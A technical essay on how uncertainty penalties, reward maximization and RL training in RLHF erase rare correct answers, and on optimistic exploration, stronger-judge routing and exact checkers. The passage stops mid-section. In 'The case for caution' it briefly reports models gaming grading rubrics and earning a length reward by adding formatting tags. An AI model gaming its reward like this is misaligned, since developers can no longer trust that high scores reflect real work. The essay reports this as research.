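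$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Without the bias, two equally good answers keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model. The bias raises that ratio to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$, so if $\alpha=\beta$, a ratio of 100 to 1 becomes 10,000 to 1.

To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of HelpSteer answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They tested whether the answer that a base model found more probable also tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. It did, with $\alpha = 0.57 \pm 0.07$ for one base model and $0.65 \pm 0.07$ for another.

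This is good evidence of a bias, but it doesn't establish how much variety the bias removes. The fit used the log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.003 for the whole answer. Assuming the rewards are on the same scale, a ratio of 100 to 1 would become 114 to 1 at $\beta=0.1$ and about 50 million to 1 at $\beta=0.001$. Part of $\alpha$ may also be legitimate, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear text may be both more helpful and more probable.

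More data of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out. The bias also doesn't show up in an uncertainty estimate, because all the labels share it.

The remedy Zhang and colleagues propose can also help diagnose whether an answer has been lost. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. In creative writing, *Verbalized Sampling* reports that this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as an ordinary request and recovered about 67% of the base model's variety. If a rare solution reappears under such a request, training has made the model less likely to offer it but hasn't removed it. A developer should try this before concluding that an answer is gone.

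Other parts of training can have similar effects. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites Liu's finding that fine-tuning on example answers preserved variety, while direct preference optimization, which trains on preferences without a separate reward model, reduced it. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, the training stage that reduces variety most differs between model families, and some models are more varied than their target data. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to instruction tuning. When a prompt called for a uniform choice among several options, more than 94% of calls returned the same one.

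### Evaluators that misjudge equally good answers

A reward model can also cause losses by strongly preferring some answers over others that are equally good. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 judgments for each of 500 pairs of answers, 31,250 labels in all. They compared these with scores from six reward models, four judge models and 56 language models. A language model's score for an answer was how predictable the answer was under that model. All three kinds of score matched the average human rating less closely when answers were of similar quality or when raters disagreed.

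Jiang and colleagues conclude that training may overvalue one of several answers that people like equally. This is plausible because a KL-penalized policy turns small score differences into large differences in probability. But the lower agreement is partly a statistical effect. If an evaluator's score equals true quality plus a random error that varies as much as quality does, the score's correlation with quality is 0.71. Among answers whose quality varies half as much, the correlation is only 0.45, although the evaluator's errors are no larger. Selecting answers of similar quality therefore lowers the correlation for any imperfect evaluator, and selecting disputed answers may do the same if their average ratings cluster near the middle.

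Noisier labels make ensembles disagree more, so some of the answers lost at a high $\lambda$ could be controversial rather than novel. The two groups need separate counts.

A judge model may give higher scores to text it finds predictable, which would disadvantage novel correct answers even at $\lambda=0$. The earlier check among correct answers can test for this, with the judge's score in place of the uncertainty estimate. If the scores rise with the probability that the judge assigns to the text, they reflect something other than correctness. Repeating the test with a judge from another model family helps distinguish a general bias toward conventional text from a bias toward the judge's own style.

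### Reward maximization

Even a perfect evaluator doesn't prevent the loss, according to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, by Sinha, Elango and Liu. They analyze a simplified policy that picks one of several outcomes and follows the gradient of expected reward. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward. Then

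$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

Suppose one correct answer has probability 0.4, another has 0.1, and wrong answers make up the rest. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, the average reward is 0.5, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. The right-hand side is $0.20-0.05=0.15$, so the common answer becomes more likely relative to the rare one, even though both get the same reward.

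The paper's description of this growth as exponential and the collapse as inevitable is too strong for equally good answers. If the two correct answers have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and no wrong answers remain, the average reward is 1, both advantages are zero, and the formula predicts no further change. The feedback depends on wrong answers and weakens as they become rare. Random variation between samples can still eliminate a rare correct answer later.

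The experiments show how large the effect can be. In HypoSpace, a benchmark where every valid answer is known, the researchers trained language models with a KL penalty and measured the recovery rate. They compared ordinary GRPO with a version that divides each reward by how common the outcome is:

| Task | Ordinary GRPO | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring causes from experiments | 16.0% | 43.9% |
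| Reconstructing 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Finding logical rules for genetic interactions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The table doesn't include the models before training, so some of the missing answers may never have been available. An uncertainty penalty can't explain the difference between the columns, because neither method used one.

In a smaller experiment, two outcomes had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to one and only seven to the other. The policy found both early in training. GRPO then shifted it almost entirely to the outcome with 35 paths, while the corrected method kept both. If one way of solving a problem can be written up in many forms, it has the same advantage over one that needs a particular construction.

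### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with an exact checker only makes known solutions more common or also teaches new ones. Yue and colleagues compared base models with trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. On the Minerva math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k=128$. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined.

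They concluded that the training made good use of the base model's abilities without adding to them. On AIME 2024, nearly every problem that the trained model solved was also one that the base model solved. The base model also found the trained model's solutions quite probable. Learning from a stronger model's worked solutions did raise the whole pass@k curve, so the limit lies in this kind of training and not in the size of the model. Two of their checks bear directly on $\beta$ and sampling:

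- A KL penalty of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.
- Sampling the trained model more randomly, to match the base model's variability, helped slightly but didn't close the gap.

Nvidia researchers argued the opposite in *ProRL* (2025). They trained models for longer and on more varied tasks, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model, and reported that these models solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training with a curriculum can go beyond the base model.

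In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@256 usually falls but dispute the conclusions drawn from this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model for 20 passes through its training problems, with eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty. Between passes 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

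Their explanation is that most training effort goes to problems the model already solves. A problem with one success in eight attempts has an estimated success rate of 12.5%, and at that rate pass@256 is practically 100%. More training on it can't raise pass@256 but still concentrates the policy on the solutions it already produces most often. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. These problems had no correct answers to reinforce, so the training worked by making the sampled wrong answers less likely.

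Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), gives each problem a weight based on how much a higher success rate would still improve pass@k. At the setting they used, the weight is 6.0 for a problem with no success in eight attempts, 2.1 for one success, 0.7 for two and 0.2 for three. Problems with four or more successes get no weight. The table shows the results on an easier and a harder benchmark:

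| Benchmark and model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, base | 64.5% | 88.2% | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500, GRPO | 77.5% | 86.6% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| MATH-500, BBG | 75.6% | 89.4% | 94.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025, base | 7.4% | 20.9% | 36.9% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025, GRPO | 10.8% | 22.6% | 36.2% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2025, BBG | 9.9% | 26.2% | 46.8% | 63.3% |

With GRPO, the model lost 16 of the 500 MATH-500 problems at $k=256$, even though its single-attempt accuracy rose by 13 points. The AIME differences look bigger but are less certain, because the competition has only 30 problems a year. GRPO lost two problems there, and BBG gained three.

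Chen and colleagues also followed problems that the base model had never solved in 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the policy lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chance can produce both changes, as explained above for recall, and the researchers analyze this sampling noise in an appendix. The experiment with restricted training is stronger evidence, because it changed which problems the model trained on and improved the total.

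The two sides agree more than their titles suggest, since both find that standard training removes some rare correct answers. Chen and colleagues add that much of this loss is avoidable, and that stopping training earlier prevents part of it. Both sides used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so their results don't settle what the largest current models can learn from reinforcement learning.

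### A controlled test of the penalty

The evidence against uncertainty penalties themselves is indirect. Coste and colleagues, Yan and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty but measured average quality, not the loss of rare correct answers. The studies of lost answers described above used no uncertainty penalty.

A simulation in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) comes closer to measuring this loss. It repeatedly drew samples from a simple statistical model, filtered them to keep those near a verifier's reference data, and refitted the model to what remained. When each round's samples replaced the previous data, the smallest group vanished in runs with 100 and 300 samples and almost vanished with 500. In another test that kept the earlier data, filtering still shrank a distribution's spread from about 2.0 to 0.24. An uncertainty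 penalty could act like this filter if it mostly measures distance from familiar answers. But the simulation used simple distributions instead of language, and the filter didn't measure uncertainty.

A direct test would vary $\lambda$ and keep everything else fixed:

1. **Choose problems with several known solutions and an exact checker.** Graph paths or HypoSpace tasks would do. Some problems should have a common correct answer and others only rare ones, so that the results separate lost variety from lost ability.
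2. **Train one set of reward models and freeze it.** The exact checker must not supply the training reward, because then there would be no uncertainty to penalize. It only measures the results.
3. **Train policies at several values of $\lambda$, including zero.** Use the same $\beta$, prompts, number of samples and number of updates, with several random seeds for each value.
4. **Add a control with shuffled penalties.** Exchange the uncertainty values at random among the answers to each prompt. The deductions keep their size and spread but no longer depend on the answer, which shows how much damage comes merely from a noisier reward.
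5. **Measure recall for answers of different rarity.** Take enough samples to see a change. If a solution's rate falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, the chance of finding it in 1,000 samples drops from 99% to 39%.

A fixed $\beta$ doesn't guarantee that all policies end up equally far from the reference model, since the penalty changes how much the rewards vary. The developer should record each policy's KL divergence from the reference model and also compare policies with similar divergences. Otherwise a penalty might seem to preserve rare answers only because the policy learned less.

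With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Policy | Accuracy | Rare correct answers found |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, sampled again | 40% | 95% |
| Trained at $\lambda=0$ | 66% | 60% |
| Trained at $\lambda=1$, shuffled penalties | 65% | 58% |
| Trained at $\lambda=1$ | 74% | 20% |

Of the 75 points lost between the first and last rows, ordinary training accounts for 35, the noisier reward for two, and the penalty falling on these particular answers for 38. Someone who compared only those two rows would blame the penalty for all 75. A better uncertainty estimate or a smaller $\lambda$ might recover some of the 38 points. If the last row had been 57%, the penalty would be nearly harmless, and the developer should look at the preference data or stop training earlier.

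The best-of-N sweep for tuning $\lambda$ can also serve as a low-compute trial run if the developer counts the prompts where a rare correct answer drops from first place. If few rare answers drop in this trial but many disappear during training, the loss builds up over repeated updates, and the developer can check recall at regular intervals to see when to stop.

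## Checking uncertain answers instead of avoiding them

Running a test, asking an expert or calling a better model can often resolve an evaluator's uncertainty about an answer. An uncertainty penalty treats that uncertainty as fixed, without considering whether a check would be worth the time and money.

Suppose a familiar answer is worth 0.7 for certain, and a novel one is worth 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. Without a check, the novel answer is worth 0.3 on average, so the familiar one is the right choice even at $\lambda=0$. With a check, the system returns the novel answer when it is right and the familiar one when it isn't, which is worth

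$$0.3\times 1+0.7\times 0.7=0.79$$

Any check that costs less than 0.09 therefore pays.

More generally, let $v$ be the value of the familiar answer and $p$ the probability that the novel one is right. The check is worth $p(1-v)$ if $p\le v$, and $(1-p)\,v$ if $p\ge v$. With $v=0.7$, this is 0.03 at $p=0.1$, 0.15 at $p=0.5$, 0.21 at $p=0.7$ and 0.07 at $p=0.9$. The check's value peaks at $p=0.7$, where the two answers are equally good bets, rather than at $p=0.5$, where the uncertainty is greatest. Checking an unlikely answer is worth more when the familiar answer is poor. At $p=0.1$, the check's value rises from 0.03 to 0.08 if $v$ falls from 0.7 to 0.2.

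A penalty does harm when the novel answer has a higher average value than the familiar one. At $p=0.8$, the novel answer has an average value of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A penalty of $\lambda=0.5$ on the standard deviation lowers its score to 0.6, so the penalized system picks the familiar answer and gets 0.7. The unpenalized system averages 0.8, and the system with a check averages 0.94.

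These figures assume a perfect check. In the original example, a check that is wrong 10% of the time is worth only 0.032. A check that is less than about 84% accurate is worth nothing, because the familiar answer is then the better choice whatever the result.

On the other hand, one check can inform many later decisions. If the same question comes up 100 times, a single label is worth about 9 instead of 0.09. Even trying the novel answer on a user can pay. It loses 0.4 on average the first time, but if the user reports the result, each later use gains 0.09 on average, so the trial pays for itself after five more uses. (Whether anyone should bear that first loss is a separate question.)

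### Choosing which answers to label

If labels are expensive, developers have to choose which answers to compare. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested four selection rules. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 candidate answers, and the rule picked two to compare. A larger model trained on human preferences simulated the judge. The researchers updated the reward model after every 32 comparisons. For the last two rules below, the reward model was an ensemble of ten small networks.

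| Rule | How it picks the two answers |
|---|---|
| Passive | At random |
| Boltzmann | Mostly those with high predicted reward, ignoring uncertainty |
| Infomax | The pair whose predicted winner varies most across the ensemble |
| Double Thompson sampling | The favorite of one randomly drawn network, then a different favorite from another draw |

They then used each reward model to pick the best of 100 answers and measured how often that answer beat an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to reach the win rate that passive selection reached with 30,000.

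Infomax, which seeks out uncertainty most directly, did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it keeps comparing answers that earlier feedback has shown to be poor. This fits the calculation above, since a label has little value if it can't change which answer wins. Double Thompson sampling compares only answers that at least one network ranks first.

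The tenfold saving in labels may not carry over to human judges, because the same simulated judge supplied the labels and graded the results. Dwaracherla and colleagues speculate that billions of interactions could increase the saving to several orders of magnitude, but this goes far beyond their data, and all four learning curves leveled off. A more basic limit for novel answers is that every candidate came from Gemini Nano. An answer that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts has a 1% chance of being among 100 candidates.

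### Turning the penalty into a bonus

To get labels for answers the model rarely writes, training has to change what it writes. Optimistic methods do this by assuming that uncertain answers are good until labels show otherwise. Hahami and colleagues derived both a bonus and a penalty from the same uncertainty. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method, VPO, that applies a bonus when new labels are coming and a penalty when they are not.

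Let $\ell(r)$ measure how badly a reward function $r$ fits the preference labels. Let $J^*(r)$ be the highest KL-penalized value that any policy could reach if $r$ were true. VPO chooses

$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\big\{\ell(r)-s\,\alpha\,J^*(r)\big\}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $s$ is $+1$ online and $-1$ offline. Among reward functions that fit the labels about equally well, the online version prefers one that promises a high value, and the offline version prefers one that promises little. Neither needs an explicit estimate of $u(x,y)$.

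Adding a constant to every score for a prompt would raise $J^*$ without changing the fit. Cen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the rewards to average to zero over a fixed "calibration" distribution of answers, which can be the reference model's.

An example shows the effect of the sign. Suppose the reference model gives a familiar answer 90% of the time and a novel one 10%, and that, given the labels, the novel answer could be anywhere from one point worse to one point better. At $\beta=0.5$, the online version assumes the novel answer is one point better, so its policy gives that answer 45% of the time, and new labels will soon show how the two compare. The offline version assumes the two answers are equally good, because this minimizes $J^*$, so its policy still gives the novel answer 10% of the time.

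VPO doesn't have to train a separate reward model. Using the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, Cen and colleagues turn the formula into direct preference optimization (DPO) plus the term

$$s\,\alpha\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

which training minimizes. Online, it pushes the policy away from the calibration answers. Offline, it pulls the policy toward them, so the pessimism amounts to an extra pull toward familiar text wherever the labels are too few to outweigh it.

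For rewards that are linear in known features, the online version's total shortfall over $T$ rounds provably grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, so its average shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. The offline shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ labels, provided the data cover the good answers. However, the online bound contains a factor of $e^{C/\beta}$, where $C$ limits the size of the reward weights. With $C=1$, that factor is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$ and $10^{43}$ at $\beta=0.01$.

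In simulated bandit problems, the online version with a well-chosen $\alpha$ had a lower total shortfall in the long run, though its shortfall was slightly higher over the first 100 rounds, as usually happens when a method explores. Cen and colleagues also report gains over standard methods with language models in both settings.

### Exploring beyond the reference model

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, asked whether collecting new labels is enough without any bonus. They proved that it isn't. Online DPO samples pairs from the current policy, gets labels for them and retrains. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a problem with just two answers on which this method can remain at least 0.125 below the best achievable value for

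$$\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. At $\beta=0.05$ this is only six rounds, but at $\beta=0.01$ it is about 134,000. The reference model in this example gives the better answer so rarely that the policy never tries it, and therefore nobody ever labels it.

Their method, XPO, adds one term to DPO. In each round it works as follows:

1. Sample one answer from the current policy and another, $\tilde y$, from the reference model.
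2. Get a preference label for the pair and add it to the data.
3. Choose the policy that minimizes

$$-\sum_i\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^-)}\right)+\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i)$$

Here $y_i^+$ and $y_i^-$ are the preferred and rejected answers, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The first sum is ordinary DPO. The second lowers the probability of the reference model's answers, as VPO's online version does when it uses the reference model for calibration.

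The earlier formula for the best KL-penalized policy shows why this counts as optimism. It implies that the best achievable value, $\beta\log Z$, equals any answer's reward minus $\beta\log[\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]$. If the labels already determine a familiar answer's reward, a policy that gives this answer less often implies a higher achievable value, which requires higher rewards for some other answers. The policy then either finds those answers or new labels show that their rewards are not that high.

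Xie and colleagues bound the shortfall after $T$ labels by a quantity that shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}/T}$. Here $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is the largest ratio $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$ over all answers and all policies that training could produce, with the distribution $\mu$ chosen to make this largest ratio as small as possible. With two answers, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is at most 2. Its definition doesn't involve the reference model, so the guarantee can hold even if the reference model almost never gives the good answer. The bound also has no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$.

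This improves on guarantees that depend on the reference model's coverage, but blind search can still require many labels. If training could produce a separate policy for each of 1,000 unrelated answers, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is 1,000, and the number of labels needed grows in proportion to it. The added term also doesn't control where the probability taken from familiar answers goes. With two answers, it can only go to the other one, but a language model could put much of it on nonsense, which would then have to be ruled out using labels.

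Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three rounds, with a learned preference model as the judge. The table compares XPO with the same training without the added term. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are chat benchmarks.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1% | 9.4% | 73.5% |
| Iterative DPO | 27.3% | 24.9% | 72.9% |
| XPO | 29.4% | 27.2% | 76.0% |

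Xie and colleagues caution that chat results can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, so the gains of about 2 points may be due to chance. They didn't measure whether XPO found more rare correct answers. The judge was a learned model, so its labels for unusual answers may have been wrong too.

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) later improved the rate, proving that an optimistic method's total shortfall can grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, $T$. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies $\sqrt T$ by 10 but $\log T$ by only 1.5. The bound measures shortfall against the best KL-penalized policy, so it doesn't count a novel correct answer as lost if the KL penalty itself keeps it rare.

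### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A developer who can't collect human labels during training may still have a better evaluator that is too slow to use on everything. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a fast model for most comparisons and send the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict.

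Xu and colleagues use a fast model that takes two answers at once and predicts the difference in reward. This removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, which can distort the disagreement among an ensemble's models. Its uncertainty estimate resembles the Bayesian last layer and grows with a pair's distance from the training pairs in the model's feature space. Xu and colleagues don't send a pair to a stronger judge merely because the predicted preference is close to 50%, since people may be divided on it and a stronger judge can't change that.

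The tests used two sets of answer pairs in which the better answer is already known. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and RM-Bench tests whether an evaluator notices small errors and ignores style. The last column shows each gain in accuracy divided by the additional share of pairs sent for checking.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy | Points gained per additional 1% sent |
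|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | – |
| | 1.9% | 88.0% | 0.36 |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 0.17 |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 0.09 |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 0.05 |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 0.01 |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | – |
| | 2.0% | 68.7% | 0.35 |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 0.33 |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 0.31 |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 0.30 |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 0.11 |

Sending the uncertain pairs to the judge clearly beat sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. Random selection gave 89.1% on RewardBench and 77.1% on RM-Bench at the largest budget short of sending every pair. On RewardBench, the benefit of each extra call fell quickly, so a developer might stop at 10% or 25% of pairs. On RM-Bench, it hardly fell until almost half of the pairs had gone to the judge. The right budget therefore depends on how often the fast model is wrong on the developer's prompts.

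Counting calls slightly underestimates how long the method takes, because the judge spends longer on uncertain pairs. When the judge evaluated 44.1% of pairs, RM-Bench took 3,007 seconds with uncertain pairs and 2,615 seconds with random ones. Judging every pair took 5,642 seconds.

The method can't correct mistakes that the fast model makes with confidence. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, sending 44.1% of all pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 44.9% to 65.3%, but sending every pair would have raised it to 78.9%. The judge isn't always more accurate than the fast model, though. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, each scored about 96% alone, and the combination reached 98.3%.

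Xu and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with these comparisons. On Arena-Hard, it scored 28.1% when the fast model judged every pair, 29.8% when 18.3% of pairs were sent to a better judge based on uncertainty, and 28.5% when a similar number were sent at random. Sending 6.4% at random gave 26.5%, which is worse than sending none. There is no obvious reason why a few calls to a better judge would hurt, so differences of one or two points may be noise.

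The advantage over a penalty for a novel correct answer is that uncertainty triggers a second opinion instead of a deduction. But the second opinion can strongly affect the reward, because Xu and colleagues treat the judge's verdict as almost certain. If they assign it a probability of 99%, it counts as a reward difference of 4.6 points, so a judge biased against unusual text could do more harm than a modest penalty. Developers should first test the judge, like any other evaluator, on correct answers ranging from common to rare.

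There are two ways to get more from each call to the judge. One is to add the judge's verdicts to the fast model's training data, which Xu and colleagues suggest but didn't do. Without this, the fast model stays uncertain about the same kinds of answers and keeps sending them to the judge. The other is to skip pairs that can't affect the outcome. Best-of-512 selection has 130,816 possible pairs, but only those involving a possible winner matter.

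### Spreading the answers when the uncertainty remains

Sometimes no better judge is available, but the system can offer several answers. It then makes sense to cover several possibilities instead of betting everything on one. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a training objective for this, called ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions). It starts from a distribution $\rho$ over reward functions, such as the members of an ensemble. In its main form, the policy maximizes

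$$\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n\sim\pi}\Big[\max_{1\le i\le n}R(x,y_i)\Big]$$

The method samples $n$ answers and several reward functions, and for each function counts only the best answer. During training, an answer gets credit under a function only to the extent that it beats the best of the other answers.

Suppose the familiar answer is right with probability 0.7 and the novel one with probability 0.3, and $\rho$ contains one reward function for each case. If a batch contains seven copies of the familiar answer and one novel answer, no familiar copy gets credit, because another copy would have done equally well. The novel answer gets 0.3. This works against the feedback loop that makes common answers steadily more common.

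GX-Chen and colleagues solve for the best policy when each of $m$ reward functions gives 1 to a single answer of its own and 0 to everything else. If policy $\pi$ gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, and its reward function has weight $w_i$, the objective is

$$\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\big(1-(1-p_i)^n\big)$$

because $1-(1-p_i)^n$ is the chance that answer $i$ appears at least once. Each further increase in $p_i$ adds less than the one before, so spreading the probability pays. With equal weights and any $n\ge2$, the only optimal policy gives each answer with probability $1/m$. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the best split is 70% to 30% at $n=2$ and about 53% to 47% at $n=8$. The usual objective would put everything on the first answer.

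The paper's claim that this diversity comes without a loss of expected reward is true with equal weights but not in the 70-to-30 case. If the user sees only one answer, the spread policy is right 58% of the time, compared with 70% for always giving the familiar answer. If the user sees two, at least one is right 79% of the time, compared with 70%. ROSA therefore suits systems that return several answers or pass them to a later check, but it makes a single answer less likely to be right.

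The spread also depends entirely on $\rho$. If all members of an ensemble favor the same answer, nothing in ROSA favors keeping any other. If one of five equally weighted members gives its full reward only to a bad answer, the best policy gives that answer 20% of the time, whereas the worst-case rule would have rejected it.

### How ROSA did with language models

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, on the MATH problems with four reward functions, each rewarding correct answers within its own range of lengths. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA covered all four ranges with the same overall pass@k. But some of the variety was padding. In the paper's example, a short solution to a simple calculation has 196 characters, while the long one has 4,245 and mostly repeats the same two steps.

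Another experiment, more directly about uncertain evaluators, gave each problem eight judges, each of which rewarded only its own target answer. Six, three or one of the eight had the right target, and the policy couldn't tell which. ROSA held up better than ordinary training and two pessimistic rules, one using the lowest of the eight rewards and the other their mean minus their standard deviation. It also had a higher pass@k on AIME 2025, a competition it hadn't trained on.

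The comparison with pessimism is less informative than it looks. Some of the eight judges always had a wrong target, so no answer could satisfy them all. The lowest reward was therefore zero for every answer, and training on it provided no signal.

The other rule fails when most judges are wrong. If three of eight judges accept the right answer, its mean is 0.375 and its standard deviation about 0.48, so it scores about −0.11. An answer that no judge accepts scores 0 and wins. With half the penalty, the right answer would score about 0.13 and beat it. So the experiment shows how badly a fixed penalty can fail, but not that GX-Chen and colleagues' method beats a well-tuned penalty.

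When only one judge is correct, even a successful policy has to cover many wrong targets. If all eight targets are different and the policy gives each equally often, it is right in 12.5% of single attempts and at least once in 66% of sets of eight attempts, but someone still has to pick out the right answer.

### What exact checkers change

An exact checker can reliably pick out correct answers, and that reliability matters a lot when correct answers are rare. Suppose a policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a judge is right 99% of the time about both correct and wrong answers. In 1,000 attempts, the judge will accept about ten wrong answers and, usually, the one correct answer, so an accepted answer is right only about 9% of the time. For most accepted answers to be right, the judge would have to accept fewer than one wrong answer in 1,000. An exact checker accepts no wrong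 answers, so every answer it accepts is right, however rare correct answers are.

Mathematics has clear examples. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a fifth power can't be the sum of fewer than five positive fifth powers. In 1966, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by computer search that

$$27^5+84^5+110^5+133^5=144^5$$

The answer contradicted what mathematicians might have expected, and a pessimistic evaluator trained on earlier work might well have marked it down. But anyone can add up the left side and get 61,917,364,224, the same as the right side, so an evaluator that checks the sum no longer has any uncertainty to penalize.

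Most theorems need a longer argument, but proof assistants such as Lean can check them in the same way. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Xie and colleagues note that checking a proof is often much easier than finding one. This gap makes it practical to generate many strange candidates and reject nearly all of them.

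Developers can safely use a language model's proof if such a program accepts it, however unusual the proof is. But the proof isn't evidence of how they trained the model. A model trained with an exploration bonus might have found it quickly, but one trained with a strong uncertainty penalty might also have found it after a very long search.

A checker verifies only the statement or tests its user supplies. A proof can be valid even if its formal statement differs from the intended theorem, so a person still has to compare the two. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover. In that case the checker isn't exact, and the calculation with the 99% judge applies again.

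A checker also can't approve an answer that the policy never produces. If training lowers the rate of a correct solution from one in 1,000 attempts to one in 100,000, finding it takes 100 times as many samples on average. Exact checking after training therefore doesn't make up for a penalty that removed the solution during training. The checker also has to supply the reward during training, and the policy has to produce the solution often enough for that reward to reinforce it.

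## Deciding where exploration is safe enough

A strange answer to a math problem takes a few seconds to check, while a strange command from an AI agent can permanently delete a company's records. Researchers who argue for caution in RLHF and those who argue for exploration often have different cases like these in mind, so most of their arguments hold only in some settings.

### The case for caution

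Training tests an evaluator much faster than people can correct it. The Nvidia recipe in *Scaling Up RL* (2025) samples 16 answers to each of 256 prompts at every step. A person who reads one answer a minute would need 68 hours to check the 4,096 answers from one step. Developers therefore often correct an error only after the policy has found it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes updating the grading rubrics during training as the model discovered new ways to game them.

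A correction can also create a new loophole. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the model left the reasoning section empty in some answers, so the researchers added a reward for length. The model then sometimes earned that reward by adding extra formatting tags.

Trying an uncertain option can be worthwhile if later choices benefit from the result. But later gains may never make up for permanent harm, such as destroying the only copy of the data or injuring a patient.

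Caution also loses little when familiar answers are good. If the familiar answer to an everyday question is worth 0.95 and the best possible answer is worth 1, avoiding novelty loses at most 0.05. This argument is weaker than the other two because the familiar answer to a hard prompt may be a common mistake.

### The case for exploration

An evaluator stays unsure about novel answers if it never gets labels for them, so penalizing those answers preserves the uncertainty that justifies the penalty. More data on familiar answers doesn't help. But dropping the penalty reduces the uncertainty only if someone labels the novel answers, so this problem is a better reason to collect those labels than to drop the penalty.

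In research, people usually want a novel answer. The familiar answers to an open problem are mostly attempts that have already failed, so even the best of them is worth little. Suppose one candidate proof in 10,000 is right, and a proof assistant can check each candidate for one cent. Finding a correct proof then costs an average of $100 in checking, and the wrong candidates do no harm. This reasoning doesn't apply to a research agent that mixes chemicals or edits the code of a running system, because a wrong candidate can do damage before anyone rejects it.

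### An agent that avoids unprecedented events

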